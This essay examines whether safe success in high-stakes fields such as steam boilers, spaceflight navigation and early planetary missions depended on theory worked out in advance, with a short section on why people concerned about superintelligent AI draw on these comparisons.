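# Fields where safe success depended on theory established in advance

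## What it means for safety to depend on theory

Most technologies improve by trial and error, as people find out why one version failed and build a better one. This method is unsuitable where a single failure could kill many people or destroy something irreplaceable. In some of those cases, engineers and scientists have calculated where a spacecraft would go, or proved that a cipher would be secure under stated assumptions, before anyone's life or secrets depended on it. Whether people must understand something before they try it, or can learn by trying, depends largely on how many failures they can survive and how much they learn from each one.

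People learned to use the high-pressure steam engine by trial and error, and many died as a result. Nancy Leveson, who studies safety-critical software, recounts this history in an essay carried by IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers in the early nineteenth century soon understood the engine, but they knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler, what corrosion did to it or why it burst. They fitted safety valves, and lead plugs that would melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. The blame lay partly with owners and operators, who had money to gain by overriding the devices, and partly with designers, who did not know what they were guarding against. The US Commissioner of Patents put the toll on steamboats between 1816 and 1848 at 233 explosions and 2,562 deaths.

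Each explosion was final for the people it killed, but the industry could try again. Whether a failure is survivable therefore depends on who or what has to survive it. Losing a space probe ends a mission but not a space programme. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) considered the extreme case, a disaster that ends humanity or permanently cripples its prospects, and concluded that trial and error cannot work there because no one could apply the lesson.

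### Safe trials and dangerous ones

Suppose a family wants to hang a rope swing from a branch over a ravine, where a fall would probably kill a child.

*Theory in advance* is knowledge that lets people predict, define or rule out an outcome before the first attempt in which failure would be grave. For the swing, school physics is enough. The rope has to hold the child up and bend the child's path into an arc, so at the lowest point it carries more than the child's weight. If the child starts from rest with the rope at an angle θ from the vertical, the pull at the bottom is the child's weight times (3 − 2 cos θ). At 60 degrees, the pull is twice the child's weight.

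A *safe experiment* is a trial whose failure people can survive and which they can repeat without unacceptable losses. For example, the family can hang a sandbag from the rope, and if the rope snaps, they lose only the sandbag. The *dangerous use* is the real attempt or deployment, in which failure is severe or irreversible. In this example, it is the child swinging over the ravine.

*Transfer* is the extent to which the results of safe experiments hold in the dangerous use. A test with a motionless sandbag of the child's weight transfers badly, since a rope that holds that weight may break under twice as much. The family can use the physics to choose a better sandbag, one at least twice as heavy as the child, with extra weight for a margin.

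The *first critical try* is the first attempt in which a serious failure would rule out another attempt. A child may have swung over a soft lawn a hundred times and fallen once or twice, but the first swing over a ravine is still the first critical try.

Much of the practical value of theory lies in transfer, which means carrying results from a controlled setting into use. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, the economist Nelson (2002) asked why some kinds of know-how have advanced quickly while others, such as schooling, have barely improved. Nelson argues that laboratory work is useful when performance in a controlled setting reliably indicates performance in use. The design must therefore either tolerate the things that vary outside the laboratory or have some protection from them. Aircraft designers could test in wind tunnels, and chemical firms could test in pilot plants.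 Education researchers had laboratory schools, but methods that worked there proved hard to reproduce elsewhere, partly because nobody could specify exactly what the successful teachers had done.

*Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning* (Pisano, 1994) provides some quantitative evidence for the same idea. It compared 23 projects in which pharmaceutical firms developed manufacturing processes. For traditional chemical drugs, which had a well-developed underlying theory, more emphasis on laboratory experiments was associated with faster development. For biotechnology drugs, whose process people in the industry often described as more art than science, the extra laboratory work did not seem to save time. The sample is small, and Pisano measured speed, not safety. Still, the result suggests that theory complements experiment by helping a team learn more from each test.

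Experiment also shapes theory. Nelson proposes that people build strong applied sciences largely where they can run clear experiments and get sharp feedback. A theory that seems to have come first may therefore rest on a long history of safe experiments.

### Necessary, sufficient, or helpful

"They could never have done it without the theory" can mean several things, and writers on this subject switch between these meanings. Here S stands for safe success in the dangerous use, T for having the theory, and n for the number of failures the team can survive along the way. P(S | T, n) is the probability of safe success given the theory and n survivable failures.

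- Theory was *necessary* if success without it was out of reach, or nearly so: P(S | no T, n) is close to 0.
- Theory was *sufficient* if having it all but guaranteed success: P(S | T, n) is close to 1.
- Theory *raised the odds* if P(S | T, n) is greater than P(S | no T, n), by however much.

The last claim is far weaker than the other two, and much easier to establish.

Scurvy is a good case against assuming that safety requires theory established in advance. The medical history *Scurvy* recounts that in 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sick sailors on HMS *Salisbury* into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy then in use. His treatise of 1753 stressed lemons, oranges and fresh green vegetables. According to the review *Vitamin C fortification*, almost two centuries passed before Albert Szent-Györgyi published on extracting the vitamin responsible. People could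 prevent the disease without knowing the biochemistry because, as Nelson explains, lime juice is a well-defined substance, and people rarely get it badly wrong when a doctor tells them to swallow it. The trial also endangered nobody except perhaps the patients, and its results applied to the next ship's crew, who would suffer from the same disease.

Boiler explosions suggest that established theory is not enough to make a technology safe. According to an essay in the IEEE PSES newsletter, by 1905 they killed 14 people a year in Britain and 383 in the United States, a 27-fold gap that the difference in population cannot explain. Engineers in both countries had access to the same physics, but Britain had enforced high standards of design and operation, while the United States had regulated steamboats and left locomotive and stationary boilers largely unregulated.

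*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) comes close to saying that theory was necessary for safe boilers. It reports that fixes failed until scientists understood how steam forms in a boiler, well after the middle of the nineteenth century, and that only then could effective procedures reduce accidents quickly. But according to the earlier essay, a federal law of 1852 had already reduced accidents on steamboats. By then the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had spent six years on boiler experiments, exposing popular errors about steam and drawing up guidelines for construction. Partial knowledge and enforceable rules made boilers somewhat safer before the full explanation arrived. On this evidence, theory made a safe boiler more likely, perhaps much more likely, but the case that it was strictly necessary is weaker than it first looks.

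A theory was necessary if a competent team without it, given the same number of survivable failures, would not have succeeded. It is not enough that the successful team used the theory.

The condition about failures matters because enough tries can substitute for a theory when failures do little harm. If a team can only guess, and each design has an independent 10% chance of working, it succeeds 10% of the time with one try and about 90% of the time with 22 tries (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90), even if it learns nothing from its failures. We would therefore learn almost nothing about the value of equations by comparing a team that had equations and one launch with a team that had no equations and fifty launches. A theory can also be necessary for success on the first try without being necessary for eventual success.

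The team in the test must also be competent. It keeps its instruments, measured data, rules of thumb and good habits, and loses only the theory. Otherwise the test would attribute the effects of the team's skill to the theory.

Nobody can run this test, because history can't be repeated, but comparing teams is a partial substitute. Sometimes a rival or earlier team attempted the same thing without the theory. Some teams succeeded with a wrong or incomplete theory, which is evidence that the right one wasn't necessary, and others failed with the right theory, which is evidence that it wasn't sufficient. These comparisons are rough, because the teams with the best theory have often also had the most money.

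### Four jobs for a theory

In the IEEE PSES essay, Leveson writes that theoretical foundations can give engineers criteria for evaluating a design, ways to compare designs, knowledge of limits, means of prediction, and underlying principles. A slightly different division of these uses suits spacecraft, reactors, ciphers and aircraft.

A theory can predict a number. For example, engineers can use orbital mechanics, the physics of how bodies move under gravity, to calculate a spacecraft's path days or months ahead from its position and velocity. This lets them aim for where the Moon will be when the spacecraft arrives.

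Theory can locate a threshold. In uranium or plutonium, each splitting nucleus can cause others to split. This chain reaction dies out below a certain threshold, which depends on the amount and arrangement of the material, and sustains itself or grows above it. People can use the theory of nuclear criticality to find that threshold and so know how far they can safely experiment. Locating a threshold differs from ordinary prediction because a long run of harmless steps towards it may look like evidence that the next step is harmless.

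A theory can define what counts as success. Testing is not enough in cryptography, the study of secret and tamper-proof communication, because a cipher may survive every attack its designers tried and fall to one they did not think of. Cryptographers therefore define exactly what an attacker may do and what would count as a break. They then prove that anyone who could break the scheme in that sense could also solve a mathematical problem that they assume is hard. The proof guarantees security only against the attacks that the definition covers, and only if the problem is in fact hard.

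Theory can also set limits on what any design can achieve. Control theory is the mathematics of feedback, in which a system measures its own error and acts continuously to reduce it. Engineers use it for aircraft whose small deviations grow on their own too fast for an unaided pilot to correct. They can also use it to rule out some designs. If the deviations grow faster than the control surfaces can respond, no flight computer can stabilize the aircraft, and it is much safer to learn this from calculations than in flight.

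Real fields use theory for more than one of these jobs. Control theory also predicts numbers, and a criticality calculation produces one. But the distinction matters when someone argues from one field to another, because lacking a definition of success is a different problem from having the definition and not yet being able to calculate how to achieve success.

### Why people worried about AI cite these fields

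*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. A chess program that picks moves to win is a simple agent, and so is a travel assistant that compares fares and buys the ticket. A theory of agency would describe such systems in general, much as mechanics describes moving bodies whatever they are made of. *Superintelligence* is AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The essay *The Problem* defines it slightly more strictly, as AI that is well ahead of humans in every capacity, including military and economic ones.

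People who worry about superintelligence cite spacecraft and reactors because they think alignment faces a first critical try with very little theory in hand. The best-known version of the comparison, in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment, is with flying to the Moon before anyone has worked out celestial mechanics. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, grants in the essay *AGI Ruin* that weaker systems can teach people a great deal, but he expects a serious failure at a dangerous level of capability to leave nobody to try again. He also worries that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to dangerous ones. His 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to lending someone ten dollars to test whether to trust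 them with a billion. The same essay denies that anyone should expect to get everything right from pure theory, and cites a Mars probe that NASA lost even though its engineers knew the relevant physics. Yudkowsky thus considers theory close to necessary for such an attempt but well short of sufficient.

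## Orbital mechanics: calculating a path before launch

A spacecraft bound for another planet fires its engines for minutes and coasts under gravity for months. Engineers calculate its path using orbital mechanics, which is much older than the rockets that launch it. According to McLaughlin's *Walter Hohmann's Roads In Space* (2000), Isaac Newton created modern celestial mechanics by building on the work of Galileo and Kepler. In 1925 Walter Hohmann, an engineer for the city of Essen, published calculated routes to Venus and Mars, 32 years before the first satellite flew.

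### Why a coasting spacecraft follows an ellipse

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force F with which any two bodies attract each other:

F = GMm/r²

Here M and m are the two masses, r is the distance between their centres, and G is a constant of nature. At twice the distance the pull is a quarter as strong. A spacecraft's acceleration is the force divided by its mass m, so m cancels out. A loose bolt and a ten-tonne spacecraft that start from the same place at the same velocity therefore follow the same path.

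When a craft moves sideways relative to the Sun, the Sun's pull bends its path inwards. At one particular speed, the path bends just enough to keep the craft at a constant distance, so it travels in a circle. If it starts somewhat faster, it climbs away from the Sun, slowing like a ball thrown upwards until it starts to fall back. It then gains speed on the way in and returns to where it began. Under an inverse-square force, this closed path is exactly an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus. The craft escapes only if it starts at more than about 1.41 times the circular speed.

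The speed at any point on the ellipse follows from the conservation of energy:

v² = GM(2/r − 1/a)

In this equation, v is the craft's speed relative to the Sun, G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, and r is the craft's distance from the Sun's centre at that moment. The symbol a is half the length of the ellipse, which equals the average of the craft's nearest and farthest distances from the Sun. An engineer can choose an ellipse that reaches the target, then use the equation to calculate the speed the craft needs at the start.

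### The cheapest route to Mars

A simple model treats the orbits of Earth and Mars as circles in the same plane, with Earth 149.6 million km from the Sun and Mars 1.524 times as far. Hohmann showed that the most fuel-efficient route between two such orbits is an ellipse that just touches both. The craft leaves Earth at the inner end of the ellipse and reaches Mars at the outer end, half an orbit later.

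Half the length of this ellipse is 188.8 million km, or 1.262 times Earth's distance from the Sun. For the Sun, GM is 1.327 × 10¹¹ km³/s². On Earth's circular orbit r and a are equal, and the equation gives 29.8 km/s. It gives 32.7 km/s for a craft at the same distance but on the longer ellipse. The craft therefore has to leave Earth's neighbourhood about 2.9 km/s faster than Earth, in the direction Earth is already moving.

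Kepler's third law gives the travel time. If P is the time for a full lap in years, and a is the orbit's semi-major axis in units of Earth's distance from the Sun, then P² = a³. A full lap takes 1.418 years, or 518 days, so the half lap to Mars takes 259 days. In that time Mars covers 136° of its orbit and the craft covers 180°, so Mars must be 44° ahead of Earth at departure. The worked example in *Orbital Transfers between Planetary Orbits* gives the same figures. This alignment recurs every 26 months, according to the Planetary Society's *Hohmann transfer orbit diagram*.

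Pointing the rocket at Mars fails because the craft starts out with Earth's orbital velocity of 29.8 km/s, and the rocket changes that by only a tenth. A team that knew nothing about orbits might well launch when Mars is nearest, 78 million km away on the side of Earth opposite the Sun, and aim straight at it. With the same 2.9 km/s, the craft would get about 16 million km beyond Earth's orbit, a fifth of the way, and then fall back.

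Aiming at the point where the planet will be doesn't work either. That point is on the opposite side of the Sun from where the craft departs, so a straight line to it runs through the Sun. A craft launched from Earth in that direction at 2.9 km/s would also never get more than 16 million km outside Earth's orbit.

Aiming a craft straight at Mars is nearly right on the ideal launch date, when Mars happens to lie within 5° of the direction in which Earth is moving. The craft would still be about 5 million km from the planet at the planned time of arrival. Without the theory, nobody would know which date was ideal.

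The actual flights looked just as odd. Two days after its launch in 1964, Mariner 4 seemed to be following Mars from 127 million miles (204 million km) away, as NASA described it. It was meant to pass Mars and then slow down until the planet caught up. Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, so engineers launched Mariner 2 in the direction opposite to Earth's motion to make it fall in towards the Sun, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Mariner Mission to Venus* (1963) explains. It would overtake Earth about 65 days into the flight.

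Real trajectories need much more calculation than this example. The planets' orbits are slightly elliptical and tilted, and several bodies pull on the craft at once. No simple formula gives the resulting path, so computers work it out in small steps. For its Venus flights, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran NASA's planetary missions, included the gravity of the Sun, Earth, Moon, Venus and Jupiter, as well as the pressure of sunlight. It had to calculate a trajectory for every minute of the day at which the rocket might launch. *Tracking and Data Acquisition Report* (Renzetti, 1965) gives one reason. The launch site turns with Earth while the required direction of departure stays fixed in space, so the rocket's heading has to change continuously while the crew waits to launch.

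### How a small error grows

Suppose the craft in the example leaves Earth's neighbourhood 1 m/s too fast, an error of about one part in 33,000. Multiplying 1 m/s by 259 days gives a miss of 22,000 km, more than three times the diameter of Mars.

The true miss is larger because the extra speed also stretches the ellipse. The outer end moves about 35,000 km farther from the Sun, and the craft takes 52 minutes longer to reach it. At the planned moment of arrival, the craft is about 76,000 km from where it should be. If Mars's gravity is ignored, the craft passes the planet at a distance of roughly 35,000 km, five times the planet's diameter. NASA's press kit for the 1964 Mars flights gives a similar figure of 9,000 miles at Mars for an error of one mile per hour during the flight, or 32,000 km for each metre per second.

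Errors made close to Earth are worse still. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so an error of 1 m/s when the rocket shuts down, with the craft moving at 11.4 km/s, grows to nearly 4 m/s by the time Earth's gravity has slowed the craft to 2.9 km/s.

Rockets of the time were not accurate enough for planners of planetary missions to rely on the launch alone. In 1964, NASA could tolerate an error of up to 30 miles per hour (13 m/s) from the launch rocket, about 0.1% of the craft's speed at that point. The craft's own small motor could not have corrected a larger error.

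### Measuring the error and removing it

Controllers have to know the craft's path before they can correct it. A ground station can measure how the craft's motion shifts the frequency of its radio signal. This *Doppler shift* gives the craft's speed towards or away from the station. The station can also find the craft's distance by timing a coded signal there and back. Faget reports in *The Evolution of Flight Control of the Apollo Mission* that tracking for the Moon flights was accurate to about 10 metres in distance and, after a minute of smoothing, to better than a millimetre per second in speed.

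Neither measurement directly shows how fast the craft is moving across the line of sight, and the direction of the antenna gives only its rough place in the sky. Analysts use orbital mechanics to work out the rest. Six numbers describe the craft at any moment, three for its position and three for its velocity, and together with the known forces they determine its whole future path while it coasts. Analysts guess the six numbers, calculate what the stations should have measured over several days, and adjust the guess until the calculated and real measurements agree as closely as possible. This procedure, called *orbit determination*, relies on theory to connect measurements from different days, so that a reading from Tuesday helps to locate the craft on Friday.

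Once controllers know the craft's path, they can correct errors in it with a short engine burn during flight, called a *midcourse correction*. Hohmann discussed such manoeuvres in his 1925 book. NASA's press kit describes the procedure for the 1964 flights, which would take place two to ten days after launch. Analysts would compare the craft's actual path with the one it needed and calculate three commands: how far to turn about each of two axes, and how long to run the motor. A station would radio the commands to the craft, which would store them and carry them out on a further signal. The motor could run for as little as a twentieth of a second. It could change the craft's speed by at most 188 miles per hour (84 m/s), a small fraction of the 32.7 km/s at which the craft in the example sets out.

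A team that can steer a craft in flight does not have to aim perfectly, but it needs the same theory to choose the right correction. Suppose that tracking just after departure shows that the craft in the example will reach Mars's orbit on time but 100,000 km too far from the Sun. Pushing it towards the Sun, the obvious remedy, would make it early but have almost no effect on its distance from the Sun half a lap later.

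On this ellipse, an extra 1 m/s along the direction of travel puts the craft 35,000 km farther from the Sun at the planned time of arrival and 67,000 km behind its planned position. A push of 1 m/s away from the Sun leaves the final distance almost unchanged and puts the craft 23,000 km behind. To bring the craft 100,000 km closer to the Sun, the controllers have to slow it by 2.8 m/s. This also puts it 190,000 km ahead, so they must push it away from the Sun by 8.3 m/s to make it arrive on time. Few people would work this out by intuition, and someone who simply pushed the craft in the direction it needed to move would burn fuel and still miss.

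Analysts can collect these sensitivities in a matrix, B, whose entries give how far each component of a burn moves the point of arrival. They calculate these entries from the equations of motion. If the predicted miss is the vector d, the right burn is −B⁻¹d. *Mariner 4 flight path to mars* (Haynes, Michel and colleagues, 1965) credits radio guidance from Earth and a single correction with high accuracy. That accuracy was also a success for orbital mechanics, because calculating the correction relied on the equations of motion.

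### The Kalman filter

A crew flying to the Moon had to be able to navigate even if the radio failed. Faget recalls that even the smallest error in the burn that sent them there "could not go uncorrected" if the craft was to re-enter Earth's atmosphere safely. The crew could measure angles between the Moon, Earth and stars from on board, but each measurement had some error, and the computer that had to process them was small.

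The solution came from a paper on estimation that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in March 1960. Stanley Schmidt, who led a branch at NASA's Ames Research Center, struggled to understand the paper but believed it held the answer to the Moon problem (Song, 2016, *Honoring a legacy algorithm*). According to McGee and Schmidt (1985, *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace and Industry*), Schmidt's group made the first publicly known application of Kalman's method.

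The *Kalman filter* combines a prediction with a new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In the simplest case, with a single quantity to estimate, the rule is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P/(P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction, meaning the square of its typical error, and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the craft's distance from a landmark is 10,000 km as calculated from the equations of motion, with a typical error of 3 km, and 10,005 km as measured by an instrument, with a typical error of 4 km. Then K = 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, and the new estimate is 10,001.8 km. Its typical error is 2.4 km, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement.

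The computer then uses the equations of motion to project the estimate and its uncertainty forward to the next measurement, and repeats the process. In the full version, the estimate includes both position and velocity, and K becomes a matrix. If measurements repeatedly place the craft ahead of its predicted position, the filter also raises its estimate of the speed, even though no instrument measured it.

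Smith, Schmidt and McGee (1962), in *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position and Velocity*, explained why the Kalman filter suited a spacecraft. The computer needs only its latest estimate and the newest observation, so it does not have to store and reprocess earlier observations. The crew can take sightings in any order and skip some. The calculations were simple enough for an onboard computer. For given error statistics, the filter makes the best possible estimate, provided the errors average out to zero and the craft stays close enough to its expected path for straight-line approximations to hold. Smith and colleagues tested the scheme in computer simulations of a trip round the Moon. Grewal and Andrews (2010) stress in *Applications of Kalman Filtering in Aerospace 1960 to the Present* that, with astronauts' lives at stake, engineers had to prove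 the filter effective and reliable before anyone could use it.

Apollo would probably have managed without the filter while the radio worked. Ground controllers had powerful computers and at least two tracking stations at all times, and Faget says they and the crew compared figures before and after every burn. Three decades later, Cipra reported one specialist's guess that without the filter, people would have devised an ad hoc method for each application. The filter made navigation better and easier, but any method needed equations of motion to make the predictions.

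### Reaching a planet without the theory

Could a space programme without celestial mechanics reach Mars if it had the same rockets, telescopes and radio as ours, competent engineers, and good tables of the planets' past and future positions?

A spacecraft could not rely on homing for the whole trip to Mars, although a guided missile can hit a moving target this way without a path calculated beforehand. *Partial Navigation Courses for a Guided Missile Attacking a Constant Velocity Target* analyses one common method, in which the missile's heading changes in proportion to the changing bearing of the target. But a missile flies for a short time and can steer hard throughout. At Earth's distance, the Sun's pull changes a craft's velocity by about 0.5 km/s every day, so countering it would use up the full 84 m/s of the 1964 motor in four hours. Holding a straight course to Mars for a hundred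 days would take more than 30 km/s, over ten times what Hohmann's ellipse requires. Homing could work near the end of the trip. With ten days left, 84 m/s can shift the point of arrival by about 70,000 km, but the team would first have to get the craft that close.

Trial and error is more promising. The engineers could launch a probe, track it by radio, see how far it missed and adjust the next one. After several flights they might have a usable table of launch speeds and results. But they would get a new alignment only every 26 months, and because Mars's orbit is noticeably elliptical, a table from one alignment would not fully apply to the next. They could launch many probes at each alignment, at great expense. A team that did this for decades might well reach Mars. By then it would also have recorded how dozens of objects move around the Sun, and someone would very likely have noticed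 that they move in ellipses.

Some of this calculation needs less theory than Newton's. Kepler's laws, which describe planetary orbits without explaining them, are enough for the idealised trip to Mars if someone guesses that they apply to spacecraft too. They give the 259-day flight time, the 44° angle and even the 32.7 km/s speed. They don't cover the escape from Earth or the pull of several bodies at once. Newton's theory didn't have to be exactly right either, since Einstein's theory of gravity had already superseded it before any spacecraft flew to another planet.

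For a programme that can tolerate only a few failures, then, the chance of reaching a planet without any celestial mechanics looks close to zero. Kepler's laws alone would improve it, though it would still be poor. With enough probes, even a team that started with no theory might eventually succeed. The Moon is an easier target because the trip takes about three days, which gives errors less time to grow, and the team could try again every month. An unmanned probe might well hit it after several misses. Bringing a crew back is much harder, because they have to enter the atmosphere within a narrow corridor. Faget explains that above it the craft would skip back out into space, perhaps for longer than its supplies would last, and below it the heat or the forces would be more than its structure could withstand.

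## First missions to the Moon and planets

By 1958, engineers could calculate a path to the Moon, but few of their rockets flew well enough to follow one. On 17 August that year, the United States became the first country to try to send a craft into deep space. The rocket exploded 74 seconds after launch because a gearbox in one of its pumps failed. *Beyond Earth* (Siddiqi, 2018) describes this launch and every later robotic mission beyond Earth orbit up to 2016, using NASA documents and, for Soviet missions, Russian-language histories and memoirs.

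### How the early attempts ended

From 1958 to 1965, the United States and the Soviet Union launched 57 craft towards the Moon, Venus or Mars. This table counts them by the outcome Siddiqi assigns to each.

| Target | Launches | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 36 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Venus | 13 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Mars | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 57 | 10 | 7 | 40 |

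The count of three successes for Venus is generous because it includes Venera 2 and Venera 3, which reached the planet but sent back no data from it.

The first attempts to hit the Moon, orbit it, land on it intact, reach Venus and reach Mars all failed, and each craft either fell back to Earth or stayed in orbit around it. The first success came on the sixth attempt at hitting the Moon (Luna 2), the eighth at orbiting it (Luna 10) and the twelfth at landing on it intact (Luna 9). It took five launches to get data from Venus and seven to get data from Mars.

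Siddiqi does not attribute any of the 47 failures and partial successes to a mistake in celestial mechanics. This is limited evidence for the theory, because a rocket that explodes on the way up does not test it. Only 26 of the 57 craft got away from Earth. Ten of those succeeded, and the other 16 had trouble with equipment or commands.

### Near misses and direct hits

In January 1959 the Soviet Union launched Luna 1 to hit the Moon, but it missed by about 6,400 km. A ground antenna had sent faulty guidance information to the rocket, so the upper stage burned too long and added 175 m/s to the craft's speed. Astronomy's *Jan. 2, 1959* (2026) traces the miss to a two-degree error in pointing the antenna. Like Luna 1, Luna 2 had no engine to correct its path, but its rocket performed better, and it hit the Moon that September.

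The American Ranger craft had small motors for midcourse corrections. In January 1962, Ranger 3 left Earth too fast because of faulty transistors in the rocket's guidance system. It then made an incorrect course change and missed the Moon by 36,793 km. Of the early losses, this comes closest to a failure of navigation, but the fault lay in one manoeuvre, and the same theory gave the right corrections on later flights.

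Ranger 4's onboard computer failed, so it could not correct its course, but it hit the far side of the Moon anyway. Ranger 5 lost power and passed at 724 km. Ranger 6 struck the Moon exactly on schedule in February 1964, but the power supply for its cameras had short-circuited three days earlier, and it sent back no pictures. The next three Rangers worked, and the last of them hit the Moon about 6.5 km from its target.

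An accurately aimed spacecraft was no use if it had stopped working. Venera 3 hit Venus in March 1966 within four minutes of the planned time, but it had overheated, and controllers had lost contact with it two weeks earlier.

Mariner 2 was the first craft to send back data from another planet. Its twin, Mariner 1, had veered off course during launch in July 1962, and a safety officer had destroyed it. Investigators blamed the rocket's guidance antenna and a missing bar over one symbol in the guidance program. NASA launched Mariner 2 just 36 days later. After one course correction, it passed Venus at 34,854 km that December and measured the planet's temperature.

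### Mariner 4

The Soviet probe Mars 1 was "dead as a doornail" when it passed Mars on 19 June 1963, J. N. James of JPL told colleagues in a memo reprinted in JPL's *Mariner Mars 1964 Project Report* (1966). James was worried about how long equipment could last in space. Mars 1 had worked for about 3,400 hours and Mariner 2 for a little over 3,000, but a craft bound for Mars would have to last about 5,500.

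NASA launched Mariner 3 towards Mars on 5 November 1964. The inner layer of the protective cover on the rocket's nose came loose and kept the cover from falling away. The extra weight kept the craft from reaching the right speed, and its solar panels apparently never opened. Its battery ran out within nine hours. Engineers replaced the cover with an all-metal one, and Mariner 4 took off 23 days after Mariner 3.

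After several days of tracking, analysts estimated that Mariner 4 would pass Mars at a distance of 253,800 km (about 158,000 miles). Only part of this distance was due to error. Because the new cover was heavier, engineers had removed the equipment that would have slowed the rocket's upper stage after it released the craft. Renzetti explains that they therefore aimed the launch slightly away from Mars so that the spent stage could not hit the planet.

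Controllers abandoned their first attempt to correct Mariner 4's course, according to JPL's *Mariner Mars 1964 Project Report* (1967), a volume on the spacecraft's performance. They succeeded on 5 December, when the craft was 2 million km from Earth. It turned 39° about one axis and 156° about another, and its motor changed its speed by 16.7 m/s, about a fifth of the maximum possible change. The Doppler signal then changed almost exactly as the analysts had predicted.

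On 15 July 1965, Mariner 4 passed 6,118 miles (9,846 km) above the surface of Mars and took the first close-up pictures of another planet. It arrived 46 minutes early and about 3,200 km farther out than planned. A single engine burn seven months before arrival had removed about 99% of its offset from the target point, and the remaining error was well within the project's allowance.

JPL's analysts were less satisfied with the predictions they made during the flight, which had errors three or four times larger than they had expected. They thought Mariner 4 would pass 12,322 km from the centre of Mars, and the tracking didn't show the true figure of 13,201 km until the last hours. They had used a slightly wrong value for the distance from Earth to the Sun. The craft had also been leaking gas from the valves that controlled its orientation.

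The leaks were tiny, but JPL calculated that an extra force equal to 1% of the push from sunlight would move the craft's point of arrival by 200 km. Sunlight pushed on the craft with a force of about 4 dynes (0.00004 newtons), so 1% of that was roughly the weight of a grain of table salt. The leak rate changed unpredictably, and the analysts doubted that they could ever fully account for it. They could use Newton's laws to calculate how any force would change the path, but they still had to know which forces were acting.

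### The Moon's uneven gravity

Newton's formula gives the exact pull outside a perfectly round body whose density depends only on depth, as if all its mass were at the centre, but the Moon is not such a body. In 1966, the Soviet scientist Efraim Akim learned from tracking data for Luna 10, the first craft to orbit the Moon, that lunar gravity was lopsided. In 1968, Paul Muller and William Sjogren used tracking data from NASA's Lunar Orbiters to map gravity on the near side, and found an unusually strong pull over all the large ringed basins. They called the causes *mass concentrations*, or mascons.

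Mascons matter mostly to craft that fly low. Physicists describe an uneven gravitational field as the field of a round body plus a series of corrections, one for each size of feature. Relative to the round body's field, the nth correction shrinks with distance as (R/r)ⁿ, where R is the Moon's radius and r is the distance from its centre. Features about 270 km across correspond to n = 20. Their relative effect at an altitude of 100 km is about a third of what it is at the surface, and at 1,738 km, an altitude equal to the Moon's radius, it is about a millionth. A probe flying past at several thousand kilometres could therefore ignore features that were important to an Apollo crew.

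A spacecraft in a low lunar orbit can crash even though there is no air to slow it down. Each pass over a mascon changes the shape of the orbit slightly, and if the changes add up, the orbit's lowest point sinks until the craft hits the ground. In April 1972, the Apollo 16 crew released a small satellite about 100 km above the Moon, and it crashed after 35 days. A similar satellite from Apollo 15, in a different orbit, stayed up far longer.

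Uneven gravity also made it harder to land at a chosen spot. Apollo 11 came down about 6 km beyond the centre of its target area in July 1969, partly because of errors in the gravity model and small unplanned pushes to the lander. Four months later, Apollo 12 landed within 200 metres of Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been there since 1967. The map of lunar gravity was still imperfect, but as the Apollo 12 lander came round the Moon for the last time, navigators compared its Doppler signal with their prediction, worked out how far off course it was, and had the crew enter a correction to the position of the landing site.

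Navigators never doubted Newton's law of gravitation, but to use it near the Moon they had to know how the Moon's mass was distributed. They could learn this in detail only by tracking craft that were already flying there. Robotic craft provided most of that information before any crew tried to land.

### Three losses despite known physics

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because of a mistake about units. The craft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and fired small thrusters whenever the wheels had to slow down. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. NASA's investigation board found that ground software had reported these pushes in pound-force seconds, but the navigation team read the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor.

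The error was hard to see in the tracking data because the pushes were mostly across the line of sight from Earth, and the Doppler shift reveals only motion along it. The navigators had noticed that something was wrong but did not pursue it through the project's formal procedures. They had meant the craft to pass 226 km above Mars as it entered orbit. Calculations after the loss indicated that it had passed at 57 km, well below the roughly 80 km it could have survived.

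At 169 km, this error was about a twentieth of Mariner 4's. But Mariner 4 had almost 10,000 km to spare, while Mars Climate Orbiter had to pass just above the atmosphere. As navigation improved, NASA planned missions that depended on greater accuracy, so a smaller error was enough to lose a spacecraft.

NASA lost Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to reach Mars. Controllers had switched off its transmitter, as planned, to protect it from the shock of opening valves to pressurise the fuel tanks, and they never heard from the craft again. With no data from the critical minutes, the investigation board could only identify the most probable cause. It thought oxidiser had leaked past some valves during the 11-month flight and collected in the tubing, then reacted with fuel there and burst a line. The escaping gas and fuel would then have sent the craft into a spin.

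Engineers had adapted the propulsion system from Earth-orbiting satellites. These satellites usually pressurise their tanks within days of launch, so a slow leak has little time to cause harm. Years of success in Earth orbit were therefore poor evidence that the system would work on an 11-month voyage.

The Viking 1 lander reached the surface of Mars in July 1976 and worked for more than six years, although its designers had planned for 90 days. In November 1982, controllers sent it new software to help its ageing batteries charge. The update overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. This cut the link that controllers needed to correct the mistake, and they failed to restore contact after months of trying.

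### Landing on the Moon since 2023

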